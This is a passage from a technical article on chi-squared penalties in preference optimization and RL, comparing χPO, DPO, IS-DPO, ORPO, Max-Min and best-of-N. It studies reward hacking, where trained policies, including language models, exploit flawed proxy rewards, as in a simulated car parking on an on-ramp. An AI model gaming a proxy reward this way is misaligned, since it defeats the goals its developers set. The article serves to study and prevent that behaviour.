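| 21 | 1.3 billion | 1 | 1 | 49 | 48 |

The rejected response that dominated its batch now has a weight of at most 4. This is probably what Huang and colleagues mean when they call the link with $\alpha = 1/4$ easier to optimize.

The last row shows the effect of clipping. Once $\alpha \log z$ passes 20, the exponential term is constant and contributes no gradient, so the weight drops to $\gamma$. At $\alpha = 1$ it falls from 485 million to 1, and beyond that point χPO treats the response as DPO would. The gradient still points in the right direction, but it loses the extra weight meant to bring an inflated response's probability back down.

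The clip on reward gaps in the original loss is harsher because it removes the gradient of the whole comparison. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the loss stops correcting a rejected response once it becomes about 37 times as likely, if the preferred response's probability is unchanged. The paper's table of training settings lists the limits −88 and 20 but no value for $R_{\max}$, so it is unclear whether the experiments also clipped reward gaps.

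The lower limit matters little, because $e^{-88}$ is near the bottom of the range that 32-bit arithmetic handles at full precision and is negligible compared with $\gamma \log z$. The upper limit guards against numerical accidents but doesn't enforce the theory's limit. Huang and colleagues support it by citing their result that the best policy's ratios never exceed about $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$, which is 21 when $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, but the clip at $\alpha = 1$ allows ratios up to 485 million.

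### The summarization test

Huang and colleagues tested χPO against DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries and a record of which one people preferred. The reference model was Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters and was already fine-tuned to write such summaries. Both methods trained on 92,900 comparisons with the same batch size, learning rate and optimizer. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's summaries of 512 posts with the summaries in the fine-tuning dataset, in random order.

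They called $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass through the data a standard setup for DPO. To provoke overoptimization, they also trained for two and four passes and with a $\beta$ ten times smaller. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three seeds, along with the $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ of each χPO run.

| β | Passes | χPO | DPO | α | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% | 1/4 | 1 |
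| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% | 1/4 | 0.1 |

(The paper's own list of settings gives $1 + \alpha$ under the name $\alpha$, so its entries read 1.25 and 2.00.)

In the standard setup, DPO and χPO tie. With more passes, DPO gets worse, as it did in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, and χPO's lead grows to ten points. At the smaller $\beta$, after four passes, DPO's model wins about 3 of 512 comparisons, while χPO's wins half.

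DPO's loss makes its collapse unsurprising. For DPO to predict a preference with 90 percent confidence at $\beta = 0.005$, the log-ratios of the two summaries must differ by about 440. Over a 50-token summary, that is a factor of more than 6,000 per token, which no sensible language model could accommodate. The loss therefore keeps changing the policy long after it has learned all it can from the comparisons. With the link that χPO used at this $\beta$, raising the preferred summary's probability by about 60 percent per token would be enough.

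χPO isn't immune to long training. At $\beta = 0.05$ its win rate falls by eight points between the second pass and the fourth, although those runs used different links, so some of the fall may come from the change of link.

Huang and colleagues also measured the win rate every 250 steps during a two-pass training run. DPO's win rate peaked after about half a pass, with a lot of variation between seeds, and then declined. χPO's improved smoothly and levelled off during the second pass. At the same $\beta$, χPO's KL divergence from the reference model, averaged over two of the seeds, stayed significantly lower than DPO's.

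In these curves χPO is already ahead after one pass, but in the table's separate one-pass runs the two methods tie. The learning rate may explain the difference. It follows a cosine schedule, so after one pass it is still at about half its peak in a two-pass run but nearly zero in a one-pass run. DPO may look worse in the curves partly because its updates were still large at that point.

### How much of this is due to the chi-squared term?

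The lower KL divergence is weak evidence about the effect of the penalty's shape. With $\gamma = 1$, χPO's penalty is DPO's penalty plus another term, so at equal $\beta$ it has to keep the policy closer to the reference model. A more useful comparison would test whether χPO writes better summaries than DPO at the same distance from the reference model, or at each method's best $\beta$. The experiment doesn't include any DPO run with $\beta$ above 0.05. The closest available comparison of best settings is the first row of the table, where both methods have their highest win rates, which differ by 0.7 points.

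χPO also had more tuning. For each $\beta$, Huang and colleagues ran a small grid search over four combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, and DPO had no equivalent. If all four combinations were really equally good, choosing the one with the highest measured win rate would still raise the result by about one standard error on average, or 1.3 points in the first row. That is more than χPO's lead there. It can't account for a lead of ten points, still less one of fifty.

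The search is more damaging to the claim of robustness. Three different combinations appear in the table, and the choice changes with the number of passes even when $\beta$ stays at 0.05. Someone using χPO would like to pick one loss and not worry about how long to train. The table doesn't show how well any single version does across all six rows, and choosing the right version means generating summaries and having them judged. A developer who can do that can also use it to stop DPO early. (The paper says that χPO is robust over "two orders of magnitude" of $\beta$. The two values it reports, 0.05 and 0.005, are one order of magnitude apart.)

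Only the second row uses the full chi-squared link. In that row, χPO leads by 5.8 points, with a standard error of about 1, so the effect is probably real. This row is the only direct evidence in the experiment for the method in the theorem.

The most dramatic results come from the link $z^{1/4} + 0.1 \log z$, which is weaker than DPO's at moderate ratios. Raising a response's ratio from 1 to 1,000 adds about $5.3\beta$ to its implicit reward, compared with $6.9\beta$ under DPO. The new link overtakes DPO's only at a ratio of about 6,000. χPO's success at $\beta = 0.005$ therefore can't be explained by a penalty that is stronger at every ratio. This lends some support to the general argument that the penalty's effect on very large ratios is what matters.

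Another possible explanation doesn't involve large ratios. DPO often makes both recorded responses less likely. Suppose the preferred response has fallen to $\log z = -5$ and the rejected one to $-15$. DPO gives the two gradients equal weight, and the full χPO link does the same to within one percent. With $\alpha = 1/4$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the weights are 0.17 and 0.11. Raising the preferred response then gets about 1.6 times as much weight as lowering the rejected one, which should slow the fall in the probability of the recorded responses. This effect comes from the fractional exponent and the small $\gamma$ together, and the theorem doesn't account for it. Tracking the probabilities of the recorded responses in the two versions would help to separate the explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

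The data also don't satisfy the theorem's assumption that the reference model generated the responses being compared. The comparisons date from 2020 and Pythia from 2023, so Pythia can't have generated the summaries. The paper rightly calls the whole evaluation preliminary.

### Tests by other researchers

Independent evidence is scarce. At least three later papers report training language models with χPO, including those that introduced PEPO and SquareχPO. Each did so to test its own method, and none applied χPO to a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

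The most informative study is *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025). They argue that DPO's loss acts like a KL penalty only while the policy is close to the reference model, because the recorded responses stop resembling the policy's own as it moves away. Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies each comparison's DPO loss by $z_w z_l$, the product of the two density ratios, up to a cap. This is importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to approximate samples from another. If training has lowered the two ratios to 0.5 and 0.1, the comparison gets a twentieth of its original weight.

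Their first experiment resembles Gao and colleagues' experiment. An 8-billion-parameter "golden" reward model labelled the TL;DR comparisons and later judged the results, so the researchers knew the true reward exactly. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for two passes at $\beta$ of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with three seeds.

At $\beta = 0.01$, χPO was the only existing method that avoided overoptimization. DPO, DPO with a supervised term and DPO with a length penalty all peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined. This is the best independent support for χPO, since a rival group used a different model and judge and found the same pattern as Huang and colleagues. IS-DPO also avoided the decline and had the highest average win rate at every $\beta$.

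IS-DPO achieved this without keeping density ratios close to the range that χPO's theory calls for. Under weak regularization, its KL divergence settled at about 30 nats, so the average $\log z$ of the model's own summaries was about 30, which corresponds to a ratio of $10^{13}$. If rewards span a range of 1, the best χPO policy at $\beta = 0.01$ can't give any response a ratio above 101. At $\beta = 0.1$, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods and still beat them. A huge ratio for a whole summary evidently doesn't have to mean that the summary is bad, since many harmless changes to individual tokens can add up to a huge ratio.

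(The paper's printed formula for estimating the KL divergence has a ratio upside down. Taken literally, it would add twice the chi-squared divergence to the estimate. With ratios like these the result would be astronomical, so this is presumably a misprint.)

Their second experiment used ordinary settings, with one pass through the data and $\beta = 0.05$. They trained on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) and, separately, on UltraFeedback. For HH, the table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset, according to a reward model and GPT-4o mini. They tested the UltraFeedback models on two standard benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 measures the win rate against a strong model's answers, and MT-Bench scores answers in short conversations from 1 to 10.

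| Method | HH, reward model | HH, GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 ± 0.5% | 71.1 ± 0.6% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with supervised term | 81.5 ± 0.4% | 66.5 ± 0.4% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9 ± 0.8% | 58.0 ± 1.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3 ± 1.5% | 67.2 ± 1.4% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 ± 0.6% | 74.0 ± 0.9% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

χPO has the best score on AlpacaEval 2 and the worst on MT-Bench. On HH it is level with DPO according to the reward model and 3.9 points behind according to GPT-4o mini. The deviations cover three seeds, but the GPT-4o mini comparison used only 256 prompts, and that alone gives a sampling error of about 3 points. Most of the differences between χPO and DPO are too small to interpret. They certainly don't suggest that χPO is an improvement when overoptimization isn't a problem. The description of the training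 settings gives no $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ for χPO, so it's also unclear which version of the method these numbers describe.

All three teams had a reason to want χPO to lose, or at least no reason to tune it carefully. Huang and colleagues had the opposite incentive. Nguyen and colleagues still agree with them that χPO holds up better than DPO when the penalty is weak, which makes this the most credible empirical claim about the method.

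### Availability

Many comparisons of preference losses omit χPO. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) compares its method with ten others on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with extensive tuning for each, but does not include χPO. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) uses four baselines, including DPO but not χPO. Its models were trained with $\beta = 0.01$, a setting at which χPO's advantage over DPO might have appeared. The paper excluded methods that normalize by response length, but this rule would not have excluded χPO.

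Training libraries may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues built their code on the DPO trainer in TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page now documents fifteen loss settings, but χPO is not one of them.

The library does have a trainer with a similar name, XPO, which stands for exploratory preference optimization. XPO generates new responses during training and encourages the policy to try unfamiliar ones, which is close to the opposite of χPO's pessimism. The example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives XPO a reward model and a list of prompts, whereas χPO would need recorded comparisons.

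Anyone who wants to use χPO in TRL's DPO trainer therefore has to edit the loss by hand, which takes a few lines of code. Choosing $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ is harder, because the only published search over them covers four combinations on a one-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts.

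## Does a chi-squared penalty prevent reward hacking in reinforcement learning?

χPO learns from recorded comparisons, but much of reinforcement learning optimizes an explicit score, from a reward model or a formula, on outputs that the policy keeps generating. Learning to score well on such a proxy while doing badly at the real task is known as reward hacking. A developer can subtract a chi-squared penalty from the score directly, without the change of link function that χPO needs.

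### χ²-RLHF

Huang and colleagues describe such a method, χ²-RLHF, in an appendix. It first fits a reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons, as classical RLHF does. It then looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over a sample of prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta \sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \eta\,\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

When $\eta = 0$, the sum is the concentrability coefficient for that prompt, so the penalty is the chi-squared penalty up to a rescaling of $\beta$. A small positive $\eta$ smooths the sum, so that it never exceeds $1/\eta$ for any prompt. Without smoothing, a single prompt on which the policy favours a one-in-a-trillion response could add a trillion to the sum, and an average over a finite sample of prompts would then be a poor estimate of the average over all prompts.

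A cap on the penalty might seem to give the policy a way to exploit the reward model after all, but it doesn't if $\eta$ is small enough. Let $m$ be the average size of the reward error under the policy, $\varepsilon^2$ the mean squared error under the reference model, $R$ a limit on the size of any error, and $D_\eta$ the smoothed sum. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $m \le \sqrt{D_\eta(\varepsilon^2 + \eta R m)}$. If $\eta \le \beta/R$, it follows that

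$$m \;\le\; \beta D_\eta + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The penalty therefore covers the error except for $\varepsilon^2/\beta$, which is the same kind of overoptimization term as in the χPO theorem.

The theorem for χPO assumes that $V_{\max}$ limits a policy's implicit rewards. χ²-RLHF instead picks its reward from a class of reward models whose values lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, so $R_{\max}$ replaces $V_{\max}$ in the bound. This class must contain the true reward, whatever the value of $\beta$. The method needs no KL term because it doesn't have to recover a reward from a policy. However, the developer has to train a reward model and run reinforcement learning, and the bound has extra terms for the finite sample of prompts and for imperfect optimization.

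### A definition of reward hacking

χ²-RLHF assumes that the reward comes from comparisons of the reference model's responses. Laidlaw and colleagues drop that assumption, because people write many rewards by hand. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. With ordinary human driving, the two go together. But a car trained to maximize average speed learns to park on the on-ramp. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, and the cars stuck behind the parked one never arrive.

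They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive in the situations that a base policy produces. For a language model, the base policy is the reference model. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The first condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second sets a threshold, so a policy that improves only a little is not hacking. By this standard, much of the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured is not hacking, because overoptimization begins when the true score passes its peak, while hacking begins only when the score drops below its starting value. An earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy turned out to require the proxy to be a rescaled copy of the true reward. The correlation condition is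 far weaker and lets the two rewards differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches.

In a task with many steps, these situations are pairs of a state $s$ and an action $a$. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of time it spends on each pair, with later steps discounted by a factor $d$ below 1:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-d)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} d^{\,t}\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

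A policy's average reward is the reward averaged over this distribution. The density ratio is now $z = \mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}$, and $\chi^2$ below means the average of $(z-1)^2$ under the base policy, without the factor of $1/2$.

### The guarantee

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and write $\tilde Z$ for the proxy and $Z$ for the true reward. A linear regression of the proxy on the true reward gives

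$$\tilde Z = \rho Z + u,$$

where the residual $u$ has mean zero and variance $1-\rho^2$ under the base policy. The residual is the part of the proxy that a policy can exploit. When the policy changes, the average of $u$ moves from zero to $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[(z-1)u]$, which by Cauchy–Schwarz is at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Taking averages under the new policy and solving for the true reward gives Theorem 5.1 of the paper:

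$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the proxy has risen by one standard deviation, and $\chi^2$ is 1. The true reward has then risen by at least $(1-0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$ standard deviations. If the same proxy gain came with a $\chi^2$ of 4, the bound would be −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the base policy.

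For a given $\chi^2$, a weaker correlation $\rho$ lowers the largest value the bound can take, despite the factor $1/\rho$. The proxy gain can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the bound is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2})/\rho$. This multiplier is 0.5 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 0.1 at 0.2.

The bound is positive only if the proxy gain is more than $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times its maximum, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This threshold is 60 percent of the maximum when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.8, 87 percent when it is 0.5, and 95 percent when it is 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1 there are problems in which a better policy exists but no policy has a positive bound.

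One reason is that the correlation can come from things the policy doesn't control. Suppose a language model's true and proxy rewards are both high on easy prompts and low on hard ones. The two rewards then correlate strongly across all prompts and responses, even if the proxy scores the worse response higher on every prompt. Training can't change the prompts, so only the correlation across responses to the same prompt helps.

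With a single prompt, if the chi-squared penalty is strong enough that the optimal policy drops no response, $z-1$ is proportional to $\tilde Z$. The true gain is then exactly $\rho$ times the proxy gain, so any positive correlation guarantees some improvement. The theorem doesn't include this advantage of the chi-squared penalty.

A learned reward with a small error on the base policy's outputs is automatically a correlated proxy. If its mean squared error is 20 percent of the true reward's variance, Laidlaw and colleagues show that the correlation is at least 0.8. (A slightly tighter calculation gives $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89.)

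### Penalizing where the policy ends up

The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' action distributions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues call this action-distribution regularization and prove that no such penalty can guarantee an improvement over many steps, whatever its f-divergence or scaling.

The proof uses a small environment. For a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and true rewards, the policy spends 90 percent of its time in states where the two rewards agree and its choices have no effect. The other 10 percent is split equally between state A, where the true reward is higher, and state B, where the proxy is higher. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy has a 1 percent chance per step of leaving A for B. Raising that chance to 2 percent adds only 0.004 nats of KL divergence per step in A, but it cuts A's share of the 10 percent from a half to a third, so the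 proxy rises and the true reward falls. With a discount factor closer to 1 and proportionally rarer moves, the KL penalty shrinks towards zero while the shift stays about the same size. Small differences in each choice can add up to a large difference in where the policy spends its time, which a penalty on the occupancy measure detects.

The two kinds of penalty are identical for a chatbot that gets one prompt and gives one response, but they differ for a language model that works over many turns with tools or people whose replies are unpredictable. A developer could still compute the density ratio of a whole interaction from the model's own probabilities, because the probabilities of the replies cancel. The chi-squared divergence between whole interactions is at least as large as the divergence between occupancy measures, so penalizing it is safe, but it can be far more restrictive.

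### ORPO

The algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues built on the theorem is occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). Odds-ratio preference optimization, an unrelated method with the same abbreviation, trains on comparisons. Their ORPO maximizes

$$\text{average proxy reward} - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy.

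Occupancy measures depend on the environment, so ORPO has to estimate the density ratio. It trains a discriminator, a second network that takes a state and an action and classifies whether they came from the new policy or the base policy. The output of a perfectly trained discriminator is $\log z$. In each round, ORPO collects experience from both policies, updates the discriminator, and uses it to estimate $\chi^2$. It then subtracts $\lambda z/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward of each step and updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With $\rho = 0.8$, $\tilde\sigma = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the penalty is 6 for a state-action pair that the new policy visits ten times as often as the base policy, and 0.6 for a pair that both visit equally often.

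Exponentiating a network's output is unstable, so ORPO clips the penalty on each step and ignores the highest and lowest 1 percent of values when it estimates $\chi^2$. Training crashed without the clipping. Both measures weaken the penalty on very large ratios, where it differs most from KL. However, making the clipping limit ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the results.

### Results in five environments

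Besides the traffic simulator, the experiments used a pandemic simulator in which the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy ignores political costs. In a third simulator, the policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy rewards saving money on insulin more than the patient's health. The fourth environment is a small grid world with a robot that waters tomatoes. Standing in a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, which raises the proxy but not the true reward. The fifth environment is RLHF. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

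| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
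| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the policy hacked the reward in every environment. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions made a large difference in the glucose and tomato environments. Replacing KL with chi-squared made much less difference. Chi-squared did better in eight of the thirteen possible comparisons. KL did better in the other five, which were the action penalties in the pandemic, glucose and tomato environments and the state-occupancy penalties in the traffic and pandemic environments. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds.

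The tomato environment gives chi-squared its clearest win. Even there, the table is somewhat unfair to KL. The paper's full results show that KL reached 7.62 with state occupancy and 7.32 with state-action occupancy at a different coefficient, still well below 9.07 and 9.17. (Chi-squared also beat the policy trained on the true reward, so the last row is not a real ceiling.)

Training with a penalty achieves more of the possible improvement in some tasks than in others. In traffic and glucose monitoring, the best chi-squared policy recovered about 85 percent of the gap between the base policy and the one trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, no penalty recovered more than 21 percent of that gap, and a KL penalty recovered the most.

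The researchers chose each coefficient by its true reward, which a developer with only a proxy can't do. The full results partly resolve this problem. In all four environments without a language model, the best chi-squared result came from ORPO, and in three of them it came from the state-action version at $\lambda = 0.2\,\tilde\sigma$. In the fourth, the pandemic simulator, that setting scored −12.18, about level with the base policy. Judging by the medians, a developer who had fixed this setting in advance would have avoided hacking in all four. But the theorem gives this value for a correlation of 0.98, so choosing it requires a lot of trust in the proxy.

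If the coefficient is too small, the penalty can fail abruptly. In the traffic environment, halving the coefficient left the median at −1.35, but the standard deviation between seeds jumped to 30, so at least one run went badly wrong. Halving it again lowered the median to −54.

### The language-model test

In the RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3 stood in for the true reward. They found that a policy could also hack the larger reward model if it was optimized hard enough against it, so that model's score is still a proxy, though a better one. The table gives median scores for most of the coefficients they tried. The base policy scored 16.37.

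| Coefficient | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |

At the best coefficients, chi-squared scored 0.13 higher than KL, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The evidence that chi-squared is more reliable is stronger. It beat the base policy at five coefficients spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so at only two, about a factor of three apart. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's, the median win rate was 52.8 percent for chi-squared and 51.5 percent for KL. All five chi-squared runs had win rates between 52 and 54 percent, whereas one KL run hacked the reward and won only 11.9 percent.

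The way the experiment applied the penalties complicates this comparison. For each sampled response, it added one of two terms to the training loss:

$$\lambda\big(z + \tfrac1z - 2\big) \ \text{(chi-squared)}, \qquad \lambda\big(\log z + \tfrac1z - 1\big) \ \text{(KL)}.$$

Averaged over the policy's responses, these terms equal the right divergences, as stated in the paper, but their gradients differ from those of the divergences. Adding a term to a loss normally means differentiating it with the sampled responses held fixed, which for the KL term gives $(1 - 1/z)\nabla\log\pi$. The first part of this averages to zero, and the second averages to the gradient of the forward KL divergence, rather than the reverse KL divergence usually used as the penalty in RLHF. The same calculation for the other term gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence plus that of the chi-squared divergence (including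 its factor of 1/2).

So unless the code corrected for this, the experiment compared a forward KL penalty with the same penalty plus a chi-squared term. Forward KL does little to restrain large density ratios. The result is still evidence that a chi-squared term helps, but the experiment isn't a fair test against the standard penalty.

### Optimizing for the worst true reward

The bound behind ORPO could be tighter. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, the proxy gain is the largest possible for this $\chi^2$. This requires $z-1$ to equal $\tilde Z$, which makes the true gain exactly 0.8, while the bound guarantees only at least 0.5.

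Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case. They consider every true reward that has correlation $\rho$ with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. The shortest way to their formula is to run the regression in the other direction, as $Z = \rho\tilde Z + v$. The residual $v$ has variance $1-\rho^2$ and is uncorrelated with the proxy, so the part of $z-1$ that lines up with the proxy can't affect it. Writing $G$ for the proxy gain $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z]$, the mean square of what remains of $z-1$ is $\chi^2 - G^2$, and

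$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] \;\ge\; \rho\,G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

In the example, the second term is zero and the bound is 0.8. This sharper bound is positive under exactly the same condition as the older one in Theorem 5.1, $G > \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. It can change which policy looks best, but it never shows that a policy is safe when the older bound does not.

The Max-Min method maximizes this expression. A second version, Linear Max-Min, assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, and protects only against changes in the weights. It also shows which weights the policy would do worst under, so a developer can see where the proxy is vulnerable.

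Liu and colleagues criticize ORPO in practice because its coefficient was chosen using the true reward. They choose $\rho$ by the estimated worst-case reward instead. They also argue that ORPO gives its discriminator too few updates in each round, so the discriminator underestimates the density ratio in unfamiliar situations and the policy keeps visiting some that the base policy never reached. They therefore tested ORPO with a more thoroughly trained discriminator as well. In traffic, this roughly halved the time spent in situations the base policy never reached, and Max-Min reduced it to zero. The table gives the true rewards, with the glucose figures again in thousands.

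| | Base policy | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |

ORPO has the highest true reward in the traffic, RLHF and tomato environments. In the pandemic simulator, it earns less true reward than the base policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Linear Max-Min was tested only in traffic, where it scored −675, and in the pandemic simulator, where its score of −9.90 was the best result.

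Max-Min does far better on worst-case reward in most environments, as expected, since that is what it optimizes. It scores −268 against −19,600 for ORPO in traffic, and −0.10 against −1.84 in RLHF, in standard deviations of the true reward. But every trained policy's general worst-case reward is negative, while a policy that never leaves the base policy scores exactly zero. In theory, Max-Min should score at least zero, so either the optimization or the estimate of the density ratio is falling well short. Only Linear Max-Min achieves a positive worst case, in traffic and the pandemic simulator, and only when the true reward uses the features it trained on.

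Max-Min is also sensitive to the correlation that the developer assumes. Of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, only two gave a better true reward than the base policy in the traffic environment, and three did in the pandemic simulator. The failures at low values are the most surprising, because assuming a correlation of 0.1 should keep the policy close to the base policy. In the tomato environment, that setting instead reduced the true reward from 5.96 to 0.13.

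The two papers also report different results for ORPO itself. In the tomato environment, Liu and colleagues measured true rewards below 1 with coefficients between 0.021 and 0.050, while Laidlaw and colleagues reported 8.6 at 0.025 and 8.0 at 0.050. Differences in implementation evidently matter at least as much as the choice between the two bounds.

### A different use of chi-squared in language-model training

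A chi-squared term can have a purpose other than keeping the policy near the reference model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models on mathematics and code, samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) generalizes GRPO with f-divergences, including chi-squared. Training uses the divergence to try to separate responses with above-average rewards from those with below-average rewards.

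The chi-squared version uses DPO's implicit reward, $u = \beta\log z$. For above-average responses, training raises $u$ without limit. For below-average responses, it minimizes $u + u^2/4$, which is smallest at $u = -2$, so training stops lowering a response's probability at that point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the response is then about 500 million times less likely than under the reference model. The squared term here restrains decreases in probability, while the one in a chi-squared penalty mainly restrains increases.

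Haldar and colleagues prove that, with exact optimization and very large groups, repeated rounds of this training produce a policy that gives only the highest-reward responses. This is desirable when a program can check the answers, but with a flawed reward model, the policy ends up giving the responses that the model overrates most. To address flawed reward models, they add a loss on recorded preferences, and they report that the combination reduces reward hacking in safety training.

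## Can a chi-squared penalty help choose among sampled responses without training?

A developer can also optimize against a reward model without changing the language model's weights. The simplest way is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to a prompt from the reference model, scores them with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. This doesn't require access to the weights, so it also works on models available only through an API.

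### Why more samples can make answers worse

Suppose 10 percent of the reference model's responses to a prompt are excellent, with a true reward of 0.8, and nearly all the rest are ordinary, with a true reward of 0.4. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. One response in a thousand is worthless, but the reward model gives it a score of 1.

| N | Average score of the chosen response | Average true reward |
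|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At first, extra samples help because they raise the chance of drawing an excellent response. Beyond about 40 samples, they mostly raise the chance of drawing the worthless response, which is chosen whenever it appears.

Best-of-N does limit how far the policy can move. Each of the N draws has the reference model's chance of producing a given response, so the response becomes at most N times as likely. The concentrability coefficient is therefore at most N. If the reward model's mean squared error under the reference model is $\varepsilon^2$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error on the chosen response to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. The best-of-N paper by Huang and colleagues combines this with the risk of drawing too few good responses.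 For a comparator $\pi^*$ and N above a certain size, it proves that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_{\text{BoN}}) \;\lesssim\; \frac{R_{\max}\, C^{\pi^*}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls as N grows, and the second rises. N alone sets both the size of the search and the strength of the regularization.

### The lower bound for best-of-N

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N can actually incur the second term. For any N above a constant, there is a problem where its regret is about $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors, even though the data cover the comparator well.

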